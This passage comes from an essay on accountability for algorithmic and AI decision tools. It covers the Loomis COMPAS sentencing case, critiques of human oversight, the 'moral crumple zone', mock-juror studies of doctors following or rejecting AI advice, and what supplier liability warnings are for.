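Even if an organisation adopted the most accurate of these procedures, it would still, on the accountability argument, need a person who can answer for its decisions. In the Loomis case, the judge had to give reasons, and Loomis could dispute them and appeal. His COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests. If the count had included another man's arrests, Loomis was the person most likely to notice. A right to contest a decision can therefore make it more accurate as well as fairer. Someone who faces punishment for carelessness also has a reason to check. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with citations invented by AI, treating this as a failure to verify and not as an excusable fault in the tool.

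The same case shows how little an accountable person may understand about a score. Loomis could challenge the 21 answers but not the way Northpointe weighed them. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court didn't know which population COMPAS had compared him with. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Supreme Court refused a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. One concurring justice thought that judges who consider such a score should have to explain its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would add work to sentencing hearings, but an appeal court could then see whether the judge knew enough to weigh the score.

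Ben Green (2022) argues more broadly that people mostly can't oversee government algorithms in the way that rules expect, and that rules requiring such oversight therefore legitimise tools that agencies should not be using. The Wisconsin court let judges keep using COMPAS although nobody had tested it on the state's population, and relied on written cautions and the judges' discretion to prevent misuse. The tool's supplier, equivant, then headed its account of the ruling, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, with the news that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, though it also quoted the condition that judges observe the cautions.

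Green wants agencies to show, before they use a tool, that it suits its purpose and that people can oversee it. This seems better than assuming that people can oversee it, because results vary. Colorado's social workers made better choices with a score, while the judge in Dane County made about as many errors with one as without. But an agency that rejects a tool still has to make the decision, and should ask for similar evidence about the people who would make it unaided.

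Madeleine Clare Elish objects that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. She calls this operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it.

The reviewer with 72 seconds for each claim is in this position. If she approves a wrong flag, her employer can point to her name on the file, even though the employer set her caseload and she couldn't see how the tool had reached its answer. This shows that naming a person isn't enough, though it doesn't defeat the accountability argument. Each party should be responsible for what it controls, so the reviewer can fairly answer for ignoring a letter in the file, her manager for giving her no time to read it, and the supplier for a fault that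 neither of them could have found.

### Jurors and the supplier's warning

Doctors who use AI have to consider how a jury might judge them. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard treatment faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not similarly protected.

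Bernstein and co-authors (2025) found that in mock cases about radiologists who had missed an abnormality, people were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had spotted the abnormality. Telling them how often the AI was wrong weakened the effect.

In both experiments, people read short written cases and didn't deliberate as a real jury would. But if real jurors react similarly, a doctor takes a legal risk by following the usual instruction to use her own judgement. If she rejects the AI's advice and is wrong, the patient's lawyer has a record of the advice she rejected. That risk may lead her to accept advice she thinks is mistaken. A hospital could reduce this pressure by recording how often the AI is wrong and having doctors note their reasons when they disagree with it.

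A supplier's warning can guide users and also shift liability to them. The warning "do not rely on this output alone" is weak guidance because it applies equally to every output, so it does not help users find the bad ones. That breadth makes it more useful as legal protection, because whatever goes wrong, the supplier can say that the customer should have checked.

FlowForma's terms make the customer solely responsible, but it is uncertain how much this protects the supplier. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. That dispute was between a company and a member of the public, so it doesn't settle what happens when a business customer has accepted sole responsibility in a contract.

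A customer can learn something about a warning's purpose by asking the supplier which cases its model gets wrong most often and what information the model leaves out. If the supplier knows, it could put the answers in the warning to help users decide when to depart from the forecast. If it doesn't know, it is asking customers to catch errors that it hasn't looked for.
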